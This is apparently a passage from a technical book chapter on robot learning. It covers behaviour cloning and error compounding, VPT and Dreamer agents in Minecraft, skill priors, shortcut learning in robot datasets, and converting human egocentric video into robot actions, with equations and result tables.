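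In a follow-up, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) moved from images to language. They asked language models to make decisions for robots that deal with people. The models labelled mute people, but not able-bodied people, as untrustworthy, for example.

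## Policies learned from demonstrations

A good visual encoder can show the drawer robot where the handle is, but the robot still has to learn how to move toward it. Demonstrations teach this by pairing the robot's camera images with the arm movements a person directed. A policy trained on these pairs can reach for the handle before it has received any reward. It also learns the demonstrator's bad habits, and sometimes coincidences in the recordings that are unrelated to the task.

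### Behaviour cloning

Suppose an operator opens the drawer 50 times by remote control, taking 20 seconds each time, while the robot logs its observation and the operator's command ten times a second. The log then holds 10,000 pairs of an observation $o_i$ and an action $a_i$. Behaviour cloning treats these pairs the way an image classifier treats photographs and labels, and adjusts the policy's parameters to minimise

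$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)$$

The loss falls as the policy assigns more probability to the operator's actual commands. It contains no reward, and the robot doesn't have to move during training. The resulting policy takes any new observation and outputs a distribution over the actions the operator might have chosen in response.

The shape of the action distribution a policy can predict matters when people demonstrate a task in more than one way. If a wide drawer has two knobs 20 cm apart and an operator uses each half the time, a network that outputs one position and minimises its squared error will learn the average, a point between the knobs with nothing to grip. A network that outputs a mixture of several bell curves can represent both positions. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this choice in *What Matters in Learning from Offline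 Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, using recordings from six operators. On a simulated task in which two arms hand over a hammer, replacing the mixture with a single predicted action cut the success rate by 58% in relative terms.

### How small errors compound

The cloning loss measures errors only in situations that the operator reached. Once the robot acts for itself, its own actions determine what it sees next. If the gripper drifts two centimetres to the left, the camera image may match nothing in the recordings, and the next action is more likely to be wrong. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

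Let a task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost that a policy $\pi$ can expect. Write $\epsilon_t$ for the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at step $t$, measured in states the expert visits, and $\epsilon$ for the average of $\epsilon_t$ over all steps. Until its first mistake, the clone does exactly what the expert would do, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case, everything after that goes wrong and each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps costs 1. Adding up the possibilities gives

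$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. If each mistake cost one step and did no further harm, the expected cost would be $T\epsilon$, or 0.1.

A cloned policy reaches the maximum expected loss of 10 only if all its errors fall on the first step, for instance if it starts wrongly 10% of the time and never recovers. If the same error rate is spread evenly across steps and any mistake ruins the rest of the attempt, the expected loss is about 4.9, still almost 50 times what it would be if errors didn't compound.

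What happens after a mistake therefore matters a great deal. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, defined $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They proved that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon$$

provided that $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the clone itself reaches. Missing the handle might cost three extra steps, and with $u=3$ the bound in the example is 0.3. A cracked drawer front can't be undone even by an expert, so $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is again quadratic. For irreversible accidents, the pessimistic calculation is the relevant one.

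Demonstrations alone don't show how often a cloned policy makes mistakes in the states it reaches when it acts. In DAgger, the forerunner of the correction methods mentioned earlier, Ross and colleagues had the expert label every state the current policy visited, then retrained the policy on the enlarged dataset. The expert has to remain available for many rounds, and a partly trained policy has to control the robot for at least part of each round.

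### When cloning may be enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) replied in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error in behavior cloning need not grow quadratically with the length of the task. The older bound holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, whereas they hold the number of demonstrations fixed. A longer demonstration contains more labelled actions, so a policy that applies the same rule at every step has more examples to learn from, and its error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer.

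They measure error over whole attempts. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the expert's policy belongs to a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that the network can represent. After training on $n$ demonstrations with the logarithmic loss above, the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in an attempt is of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the attempt lasts. If the total cost of an attempt can't exceed $R$, then up to a constant factor

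$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\lesssim\;R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Both results give a bound of 10 in the original example. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows at most a 10% chance of ever departing from the expert, and 10% of the maximum shortfall of 100 is 10. If the task doubles to 200 steps, the older bound rises to 40 with the error rate fixed, while the newer one rises only to 20 with the 10% chance fixed. If an attempt either passes or fails, so that $R=1$, the newer bound is 0.1 at either length. In the experiments by Foster and colleagues, which included an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

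The more favourable result depends on the network being able to represent what the expert does. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) questions this assumption for physical robots, because wear and manufacturing differences change a robot's proportions and dynamics. Even recordings from a robot of the same make and model may contain behaviour that the learner can't reproduce exactly. An operator may also rely on information that the robot doesn't receive, such as the click of a latch. The result also depends on all steps sharing one rule. If every step needed its own rule, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$ and the advantage would disappear.

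Both analyses also assume that the robot works in the same kind of kitchen as the demonstrator, so neither offers a guarantee for an unfamiliar one.

### Operator skill and the choice of checkpoint

Real operators differ in skill, and Mandlekar and colleagues measured how much this affects a clone. For each task, they collected 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and 300 from a group of six, of whom two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The table shows success rates in per cent on two simulated tasks, moving a can between bins and fitting a square nut over a rod. One clone acts on the current observation alone, and the other has a recurrent network that remembers earlier ones.

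| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 from adequate operators | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 from experienced operators | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 inexperienced and 100 experienced | 76.0 | 100 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 200 from one experienced operator | 95.3 | 100 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

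The demonstrators' skill mattered most on the task that needed precision. Adding clumsy demonstrations to good ones improved the cloned policy that had memory but hurt the one that didn't, so whether mixed data helps depends on the learner. People don't act on the current view alone, and memory may help the policy tell which stage of a movement it is in.

Offline reinforcement learning doesn't always handle demonstrations of mixed quality better than plain cloning, even though it uses recorded rewards to prefer some recorded actions over others. On the can task, one such algorithm, BCQ, succeeded 75.3% of the time, against 64.7% for plain cloning, when the recordings came from another learning program. With recordings from six people, BCQ's success rate was 62.7%, against 86.0% for cloning. The researchers then built an easier test, in which one operator recorded a success and a deliberate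 failure from each of 100 starting positions, throwing the can out of the bin in the failures. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time, against 64.0% for cloning. Including failures in a dataset evidently doesn't ensure that an algorithm will learn to avoid them.

Training produces a series of saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and someone has to choose which one to use. Success rates can change sharply from one checkpoint to the next. In simulation, Mandlekar and colleagues tested up to 40 checkpoints per run, with 50 attempts each, and reported the best. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations, or taking the last one, gave success rates that were 10% to 100% lower in relative terms. A policy with a low average error can still make errors at the moment of grasping.

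The rates in the table are therefore optimistic, because nobody can run 2,000 trials on a physical arm to choose a policy. On a real robot, the researchers used the final checkpoint and got success rates of 96.7% for lifting a cube, 73.3% for the can task, and 3.3% for assembling a small frame and hanging a tool on it. The algorithms predate today's large pretrained policies, so their ranking is now mostly of historical interest. But choosing a checkpoint is still a problem wherever researchers use training loss as a proxy for success.

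### Labelling video with an inverse dynamics model

Recordings with known actions are expensive, but the web has huge amounts of video without recorded actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used such video in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools in a randomly generated world. Their agent received the screen image and controlled the mouse and keyboard 20 times a second, as a person would. Even collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. An agent with a one-half chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in $10^{18}$ tries.

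The researchers paid people to play while software recorded their inputs, and used 1,962 hours of this to train an inverse dynamics model. This is a network that works out which action a player took from the frames before and after it. It differs from a policy in what it can see:

$$\text{inverse dynamics: } p(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_T)\qquad\qquad \text{policy: } \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

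The inverse dynamics model infers an action from the frames before and after it, which is easy when, for example, a door is shut in one frame and open in the next. A policy has to predict the action beforehand, which requires guessing what the player wants. On held-out recordings, the inverse dynamics model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy did to predict actions equally well.

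A web search then returned about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. A filter trained on 8,800 labelled images removed footage with logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode, leaving about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model predicted the actions in the remaining video, and behavioural cloning on the video and predicted actions produced a policy with 500 million parameters.

This policy could chop down trees, make planks and sometimes build a crafting table, which players need to make most of the game's later tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further cloning on recordings of people building a simple house raised that rate 213-fold, and the policy began making stone tools. In a comparison of dataset sizes, only policies trained on more than 5,000 hours of play made crafting tables without fine-tuning. Only the policy trained on all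 70,000 hours and then on the house recordings made stone tools.

Reinforcement learning came last. The agent had ten minutes to obtain a diamond pickaxe and received a reward for each item on the way. It played about 1.3 million games, which amounts to some 194,000 hours or 22 years of continuous play. What it achieved depended on where it started:

- **From random parameters**, it earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably.
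- **From the cloned policy**, it got as far as mining iron ore and building furnaces, but never smelted the iron.
- **From a version cloned further on videos of the early game**, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

Human players given the same goal managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. The best agent also needed a penalty for drifting too far from its cloned starting policy. Without the penalty, progress stalled early.

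The failure at the furnace shows how the prior limited what the agent could discover. The video included people smelting iron, but Baker and colleagues suggest that the clone was so unlikely to try it that reinforcement learning had no successes to learn from. Further training on early-game video overcame this, even though in their tests it taught the clone no obviously new skill and only improved the ones it already had.

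Much less labelled data could have been enough. Policies cloned with labels from a model trained on about 100 hours of play crafted roughly as much as policies whose labels came from models trained on more. The researchers estimated that 100 hours of this data would cost about $2,000.

### Practising inside a learned world

Twenty-two years of trial and error is feasible in a game that runs on many computers at once, but not on a robot that may damage itself or its surroundings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) had their agent, Dreamer 4, practice in a simulation that it learned from recordings. It trained only on the 2,541 hours of play by paid players that Baker and colleagues had released, and did not play the real game until its final test.

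Its core is a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next from what it has seen so far and the action it takes. One part compresses each video frame into a short code, and another generates the codes for future frames one at a time. The researchers then added outputs for the policy and for the expected reward. They trained the policy by cloning, and trained the reward output on events logged in the recordings, such as obtaining an item.

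In the last stage, the agent practises. The world model starts from a recorded moment, the policy chooses an action, the model generates the following frame, and so on. A critic supplies an estimate $v_t$ of the reward to come. Subtracting it from the return $R_t$, which combines the rewards predicted along the imagined sequence with the critic's later estimates, gives the advantage $A_t=R_t-v_t$. The policy then minimises

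$$L(\theta)=\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}})$$

Here $s$ is an imagined state, $D^-$ contains the cases with a negative advantage, $D^+$ contains the rest, $\alpha=0.5$, and $\beta=0.3$. The first term makes actions in $D^-$ less likely, the second makes those in $D^+$ more likely, and the third keeps the policy close to the cloned one. Only the sign of the advantage matters, so a task with large rewards can't outweigh the others.

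In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. A policy cloned from the same recordings but built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Cloning from the world model's features worked better than cloning from Gemma's even before any imagined practice, which then improved success and speed.

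An earlier agent in the same series, Dreamer 3, shows that human data isn't strictly necessary. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy trained in Minecraft found diamonds without any human recordings. But Dreamer 3 learned in the live game and used a simplified crafting command.

| Agent | Human play used | Own practice in the game | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
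| VPT with reinforcement learning | 1,962 labelled hours, about 70,000 unlabelled | About 194,000 hours | Almost 20% of 10-minute games |
| Dreamer 3 | None | About 1,400 hours | Found by every trained agent |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 labelled hours | None | 0.7% of 60-minute games |

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, counting all 270,000 hours of video found on the web. VPT trained on 70,000 hours, which makes the ratio about 28. Dreamer 4 also received a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to pursue next, while the VPT policies received no instructions.

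The most interesting evidence on generalisation comes from the world model, which the researchers trained on all the video but with actions for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of image similarity, the model achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement in prediction that having every action would have brought. In another test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, and video alone for its two other dimensions, which look very different. The model still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement in those dimensions. These scores cover predictions 16 frames ahead, so they don't show that an agent could play well there.

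A policy can practice inside a learned world model instead of the real environment, but it will learn the model's errors. Human players could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulated Minecraft, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's context covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. How well it simulates danger also depends on which accidents the recordings include. Hafner and colleagues trained another version on real robot footage and let people steer a simulated arm, which tested the simulator but not yet a policy trained in it.

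### Skills as a vocabulary

Cloning gives an agent one complete way of behaving, while skill-prior methods break recordings into short movements that the agent can recombine for a new task.

Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) developed a well-known version called SPiRL in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*. Their program cuts recordings into snippets of, say, ten actions. An encoder $q$ compresses each snippet into a short code $z$, and a decoder $p$ turns the code back into actions. Training maximises

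$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(a_1,\dots,a_{10}\mid z)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid a_1,\dots,a_{10})\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that a new code drawn from that curve also decodes into a plausible movement. Another network, the skill prior, learns which codes are likely in each situation. For example, it learns that a reach usually comes next when the gripper is open and far from the handle.

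During reinforcement learning, the agent chooses codes instead of individual actions, so a drawer task with 200 commands takes only 20 choices. If each choice had a one-in-two chance of being right, a random success would take about a million attempts on average, compared with $2^{200}$ if the agent chose every command separately. The prior improves the odds further by steering the agent towards skills that people used in similar situations. Pertsch and colleagues found this guidance essential, because an agent with a large set of skills still explored poorly without it.

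However, an agent using SPiRL cannot open the push latch if none of the snippets contains a short, firm press, because no code will produce one. PARROT, introduced in *Parrot: Data-Driven Behavioral Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020), avoids this problem by transforming single actions instead of compressing sequences. It learns an invertible function $a=f_\phi(z;o)$ from successful trials on earlier tasks. Random values of $z$ then produce useful-looking actions for the current image, such as a reach towards an object. Because the function is invertible, every possible action, including the press, has a corresponding value of $z$. The agent can therefore still learn to press, but it will rarely do so by chance, and it has to make a longer sequence of decisions than with SPiRL.

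Latent space priors extend the idea to recordings without actions. In *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors*, Gehring, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) started from motion capture, which records how people move but not the joint commands a robot would need. One network learned which movements tend to follow each other. A separate low-level policy learned, through practice in simulation, to make a humanoid body perform these movements. A third policy then chose among movements to solve new tasks, and it learned faster and reached better final performance than agents without the prior.

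All three methods focus early exploration on purposeful movement, which should reduce flailing. But a smooth, human-like reach can still knock over a glass that wasn't there during the recording. Another method, SAFER, therefore builds safety into the skills.

### Copied shortcuts

A policy can match the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly and still base them on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with recordings of a driver who brakes for pedestrians. The recordings show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on them can predict braking from the light and ignore the road. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking. A second policy, trained on the same recordings with the dashboard covered, has to detect the pedestrians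 and drives better.

The first clone, which sees the brake light, has more information and a lower training loss, so adding sensors won't expose the problem. Testing on held-out recordings won't either, because the same driver is braking in them and the light is just as reliable. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then queried an expert or ran trials in the environment to find which subset caused the expert's actions. Both methods need more than the original recordings, and trials in a car would mean testing some policies that don't brake.

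Mandlekar and colleagues saw a similar effect on a robot arm. When they added the gripper's velocity or the arm's joint readings to the inputs of policies that already received the objects' positions, success fell by 49% to 88% in relative terms. They suspected that the policies overfit to information the task didn't need. The relative drop was only 2% to 29% for policies that used camera images.

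Large robot datasets create another kind of shortcut. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one laboratory's data and the can from another's. The researchers also fine-tuned the policy π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from camera position A and demonstrations of another filmed from position B. When π0 received the second instruction from position A, it carried out the first, because it had linked the camera position to the action and ignored the words.

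Their explanation is statistical. Let $u$ stand for what should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ for what shouldn't, such as the camera angle. In a collection made of two equally large datasets with no overlap in either, knowing $v$ reveals which dataset a recording belongs to, and therefore something about $u$. Xing and colleagues measure this link on a scale from 0 to 1 with normalised mutual information, and show that it equals

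$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of $u$ and $v$ within each dataset, measured in bits. If each laboratory films one object position from one angle, $C=0$ and the link is perfect. With two equally common positions and two angles in each laboratory, $C=4$ and the link falls to 0.5. With eight of each, $C=12$ and it falls to 0.25.

Overlap between the datasets weakens the link as well. If both laboratories film the same positions from the same angles in the same proportions, the link disappears because the camera angle no longer predicts the task. A larger collection therefore isn't necessarily more diverse in a way that weakens the link. A third laboratory with its own objects, camera and background adds recordings, but it also adds another background that predicts a particular set of actions.

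Open X-Embodiment has both weaknesses. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of its component datasets and found each far less varied than typical image collections, with little visual overlap between them. Even DROID, a newer dataset that aimed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude on their measure. The written instructions are fairly similar across datasets. The researchers suggest this makes the shortcut worse, because networks tend to learn the largest differences first, and here those are in the scenery.

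They recommend varying objects, positions and cameras independently within each dataset, and sharing some of them between datasets. They also report that carefully chosen alterations to existing recordings, an option when new ones are impractical, reduced shortcuts and improved generalisation for π0 in simulation and on a real robot. Their formula assumes that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each laboratory's data. If an operator always moves the camera closer for small objects, that dataset contains its own shortcut, and more recordings made the same way will strengthen it.

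## Actions learned from human video

Robot recordings tend to show each task with one laboratory's table, camera and background. People wearing head-mounted cameras do similar tasks in thousands of kitchens and workshops, so their video could weaken the association between a task and one setting. But a video of someone opening a drawer contains no commands for a robot arm. An encoder can learn what drawers look like from such footage, while a policy needs a substitute for the missing actions. Most recent projects reconstruct the person's hand motion and treat it as robot motion.

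### From a filmed hand to a robot command

Learning actions from human video starts with estimating the hand's pose in each frame. *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists several programs, such as HaMeR and WiLoR, that do this from a single colour image. Many programs use MANO, a standard model that describes a hand's shape and the bend of its joints with a short list of numbers. A common output is 21 three-dimensional points, including one for the wrist. Because the camera moves with the wearer's head, other software estimates the camera's path from how fixed parts of the room shift between frames.

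The reconstructed motion then has to fit a machine. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, reduce both hands at each moment to 16 numbers:

$$a_t=[\,p_t^L,\;q_t^L,\;g_t^L,\;p_t^R,\;q_t^R,\;g_t^R\,]$$

For the left hand $L$ and the right hand $R$, $p$ is the wrist's position in metres (three numbers), $q$ is its orientation (four numbers), and $g$ is how far the gripper is open, from 0 to 1. The vector leaves out the finger joints, so it can describe a person or a robot with two grippers.

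Positions need a reference point. Let $T_{WE}(t)$ be the position and orientation of the wrist in the room, and $T_{WC}(t)$ those of the camera. The wrist as seen from the camera is

$$T_{CE}(t)=T_{WC}(t)^{-1}\,T_{WE}(t)$$

Ignoring rotation, if the camera is 2.0 metres along the room and the wrist is at 2.4, the wrist is 0.4 metres ahead of the camera. This relative position matches the policy's input, which is also a camera image. But if the person leans in, moving the camera forward 10 centimetres while holding the hand still, the distance drops to 0.3 metres and the data wrongly record a hand movement.

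*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording how far the wrist has moved and turned since the start of each short sequence. In simulation, Ma and colleagues got better results with positions relative to the camera, provided they then trained the policy on the robot it would control. For robots the policy had never controlled, they switched to displacements, because camera height and angle vary between robots.

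Datasets also differ in which way their axes point. In some, $y$ points down and $z$ forward, so the program multiplies their coordinates by $\operatorname{diag}(1,-1,-1)$ to make $y$ point up and $z$ backward. It also rotates each wrist's axes so that one always runs from the wrist to the knuckle of the middle finger. To measure the effect of alignment, the researchers trained one model on 1,000 hours of aligned data from four sources and another on the same clips with the original coordinates, then trained both on the same robot demonstrations. They tested both models on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated set of 50 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. Alignment raised the success rate from 43.2% to 52.2% with new backgrounds and table textures, and from 18.0% to 26.4% when clutter, lighting and table height varied as well.

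The gripper opening comes from the distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

$$g=\min\Bigl(1,\ \max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{d-d_0}{d_1-d_0}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

The researchers set the reference distances $d_0$ (closed hand) and $d_1$ (open hand) separately for each dataset. The minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 1. With references of 2 and 10 centimetres, a distance of 4 centimetres gives an opening of 0.25. The formula suits a pinch grip, but someone who hooks four fingers behind a drawer handle may leave the thumb far from the index finger, and the formula then gives an open gripper during the pull.

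A robot with fingers needs more detail. Zheng and colleagues convert the 21 hand points into angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand. In this step, called retargeting, a program searches for angles that reproduce the human pose within the joints' limits. The policy then learns to predict a short sequence of wrist and hand movements from the current image and a written instruction, much as in behaviour cloning.

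### Which footage survives

Errors in this chain are common, especially in internet video, so much of the work is discarding footage. Ma and colleagues started with 104,289 hours from five collections and kept 50,000. They projected each estimated wrist position back into the image to check that the hand was visible. If only one hand was visible, they kept the clip but trained on that hand alone. They cut clips wherever the estimated path of a hand or camera jumped, trimmed inactive stretches from the ends, and discarded segments in which the hands moved less than 70% of the time.

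The share of footage kept ranged from 98% for Gen-HumanEgo, a dataset with carefully reconstructed hands, to 17% for a subset of EgoVerse. The researchers kept 45% of HumanNet, a collection of internet video that supplied most of the final hours. Some of the discarded HumanNet footage may have been usable, because the researchers describe a selection step for HumanNet in addition to quality checks, and the final total is exactly 50,000 hours. The clips they kept last about five seconds on average.

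Filtering can also remove examples of caution that the policy could have learned from. If a person stops to check that nothing is in the way of a drawer before reaching for it, the program may remove the pause as idle time.

### Latent actions and three-dimensional scenes

Researchers can also avoid tracking hands altogether. A latent-action model takes two successive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and compresses the difference between them into a short code $z_t$. A second network must then rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

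$$z_t\sim q(z\mid o_t,o_{t+1}),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=T(o_t,z_t)$$

Suppose the drawer is shut in the first frame and slightly open in the next. The second network already has the first frame, so the code only has to convey that the drawer front moved, not what the cabinet or the wallpaper looks like. A penalty on the amount of information in the code helps keep out other details. A human hand and a robot gripper that produce the same movement could then get similar codes. Unlike the Minecraft labelling model in the previous section, which learned from recorded key presses, a latent-action model needs no recorded actions.

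LAPA (latent action pretraining) applied this idea to vision-language-action models in 2024. A policy first learns to predict the code from the current image and the instruction, then learns from a smaller set of robot recordings to output real commands.

The weakness is that a code can represent any change in the image. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may mix changes the actor controls with changes the actor doesn't. If the camera wearer turns round or a cloud dims the room while the drawer opens, the code may represent that change too.

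*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from a group at the retailer JD, uses both explicit and latent actions as supervision. Its training data include over 53,000 hours of human video. Clips with reliable hand tracking supply explicit wrist movements. Where tracking fails, the group keeps clips that a filter based on hand tracking would discard, and uses them only for latent actions, which help train a model that predicts how scenes change.

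HOP (hand-object interaction pretraining, 2024), by contrast, reconstructs both the hand and the object in a shared three-dimensional space. It converts the hand's motion into robot motion and trains a general policy on the resulting trajectories. Researchers can then adapt that policy with behavior cloning or reinforcement learning. Including the object should help, because the right way to grasp depends on where the object is.

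Reconstruction also introduces more possible errors. Lin and colleagues explain that the hand hides part of the object, and that one camera image fits many three-dimensional scenes. For example, a mug 40 centimetres away looks the same as a mug twice as large at 80 centimetres. Even a perfect reconstruction leaves out the forces involved.

Ma and colleagues tested how much explicit hand movements add to video alone by pretraining their model on the same 1,000 hours with and without them. After learning only to predict future video, the model succeeded in 13.0% of simulated trials with new backgrounds. Adding hand movements for about half of the footage raised this to 34.8%, and the gap widened with further pretraining. This suggests that tracking hands is worth the effort, but the comparison didn't include latent actions, which might recover some of the difference.

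### An hour of people against an hour of robots

The main attraction of human video is that there is far more of it than robot data. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi et al., 2026) estimates that all public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours, while HumanNet contains a million hours of human activity, over 800,000 of them egocentric. Even a low-cost station for teleoperating a two-armed robot costs about $20,000. Fifty people took a year to collect the 350 hours in the DROID robot dataset, whereas 14,228 factory workers recorded the 100,405 hours of video in Egocentric-100K. Both datasets average about seven hours per person, but the factory workers could record while doing their jobs.

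*HumanScale* tested whether human video, which is cheaper to collect than robot recordings, is also less useful for pretraining. The researchers pretrained one copy of a world-action model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Both copies started from Wan2.2, a general video generator, and received the same post-training on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. The researchers then measured each copy's error in predicting the actions in robot recordings it had not seen. The values for the model without pretraining are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

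| Pretraining after Wan2.2 | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on 25 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

On the 25 other tasks, the body of the paper reports 24% lower validation loss for human video pretraining than for no pretraining. Compared with robot pretraining, the error was 20% lower on those tasks and 6% lower on the original 15. The abstract gives the first figure as a "24% lower validation loss" "with the same amount of pretraining data", which reads like a comparison with robot recordings.

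In the real-robot trials reported in the abstract, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of trials with familiar objects and 90.0% with new ones, while the model without pretraining succeeded in 40.0% and 0%. These results show that pretraining on human video helps, but not how it compares with pretraining on robot recordings, because the trials did not include the model pretrained that way.

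Two features of the design favour human video. First, the datasets were matched by hours, but 100 hours contained about 45,000 human movements and only 8,000 robot ones. The researchers count this as an advantage of human data, which is fair if the question is how useful an hour of each kind of data is. Second, they removed the post-training and test tasks from the robot pretraining data but describe no similar step for the human video, which may well have shown people doing the same chores.

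*Open-HumanWAM* later made the missing comparison of success rates, but only in simulation. Models pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video succeeded 52.3% of the time with new backgrounds, compared with 45.6% for those pretrained on robot recordings. With everything varied, the figures were 27.6% and 22.4%. At 100 hours, the models pretrained on robot recordings did slightly better in both tests. This is not independent confirmation, because the two papers share their first author, Juncheng Ma, their corresponding author, Daquan Zhou, and many other authors.

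### How far more video helps

Several groups have tested whether the gains continue as the amount of human video increases. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a VLA on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video, then taught it five difficult tasks for a robot with human-like hands, including separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. They used 100 robot demonstrations for each task except rolling up a shirt, which had 20. The average task completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. With only 1,000 or 2,000 hours, the model began to overfit before pretraining ended.

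The error in predicting human hand movements in new video fell as the robot's score rose. The researchers fitted it with the formula

$$L=0.024-0.003\,\ln D$$

and described $D$ as the number of hours. That can't be right, because the formula would give a negative squared error beyond about 3,000 hours. If $D$ is in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested, which is plausible. Each doubling of the video then lowers the error by about 0.002.

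*Open-HumanWAM* covers a wider range, from 100 to 50,000 hours. The figures below are success rates in simulation for its stronger design, each from 2,500 trials. This design generates a short video of the future, then infers actions that would produce it.

| Human video before robot training | New backgrounds | Everything varied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
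| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In the plain scene where the robot demonstrations were recorded, success stayed between 87% and 89% regardless of the amount of human video. The policy had already learned about as much as it could about that scene from the robot demonstrations, and human video helped when the scene changed.

Success rises roughly with the logarithm of the hours, so each equal gain takes more hours than the last. With new backgrounds, the first 100 hours added 20 percentage points and the next 49,900 added 24. If the trend continued, another nine points would take about half a million hours. The researchers also used larger training batches for larger collections and reported the best saved copy of the model for each test condition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

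A simpler intervention, randomly altering the colours and brightness of images during robot training, had a similar effect. In two of the paper's other experiments, models pretrained on the same 1,000 hours achieved 62.0% with new backgrounds without these alterations and about 83% with them. The second figure is higher than the 50,000-hour model's score without the alterations. The two experiments had other purposes, but their reported settings otherwise match closely. The earlier findings on encoders were similar, in that varied training images removed much of the advantage of pretraining.

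The variety of the human video also matters. Ma and colleagues built two series of collections that both ended in the same 5,000 hours, covering 2,288 tasks. The 100-hour collection covered only 62 tasks in one series and all 2,288 in the other. Success rose more steeply in the series that began with 62 tasks. Since both series ended with the same collection, this implies that 100 hours of video covering few tasks are worth less than 100 hours covering many.

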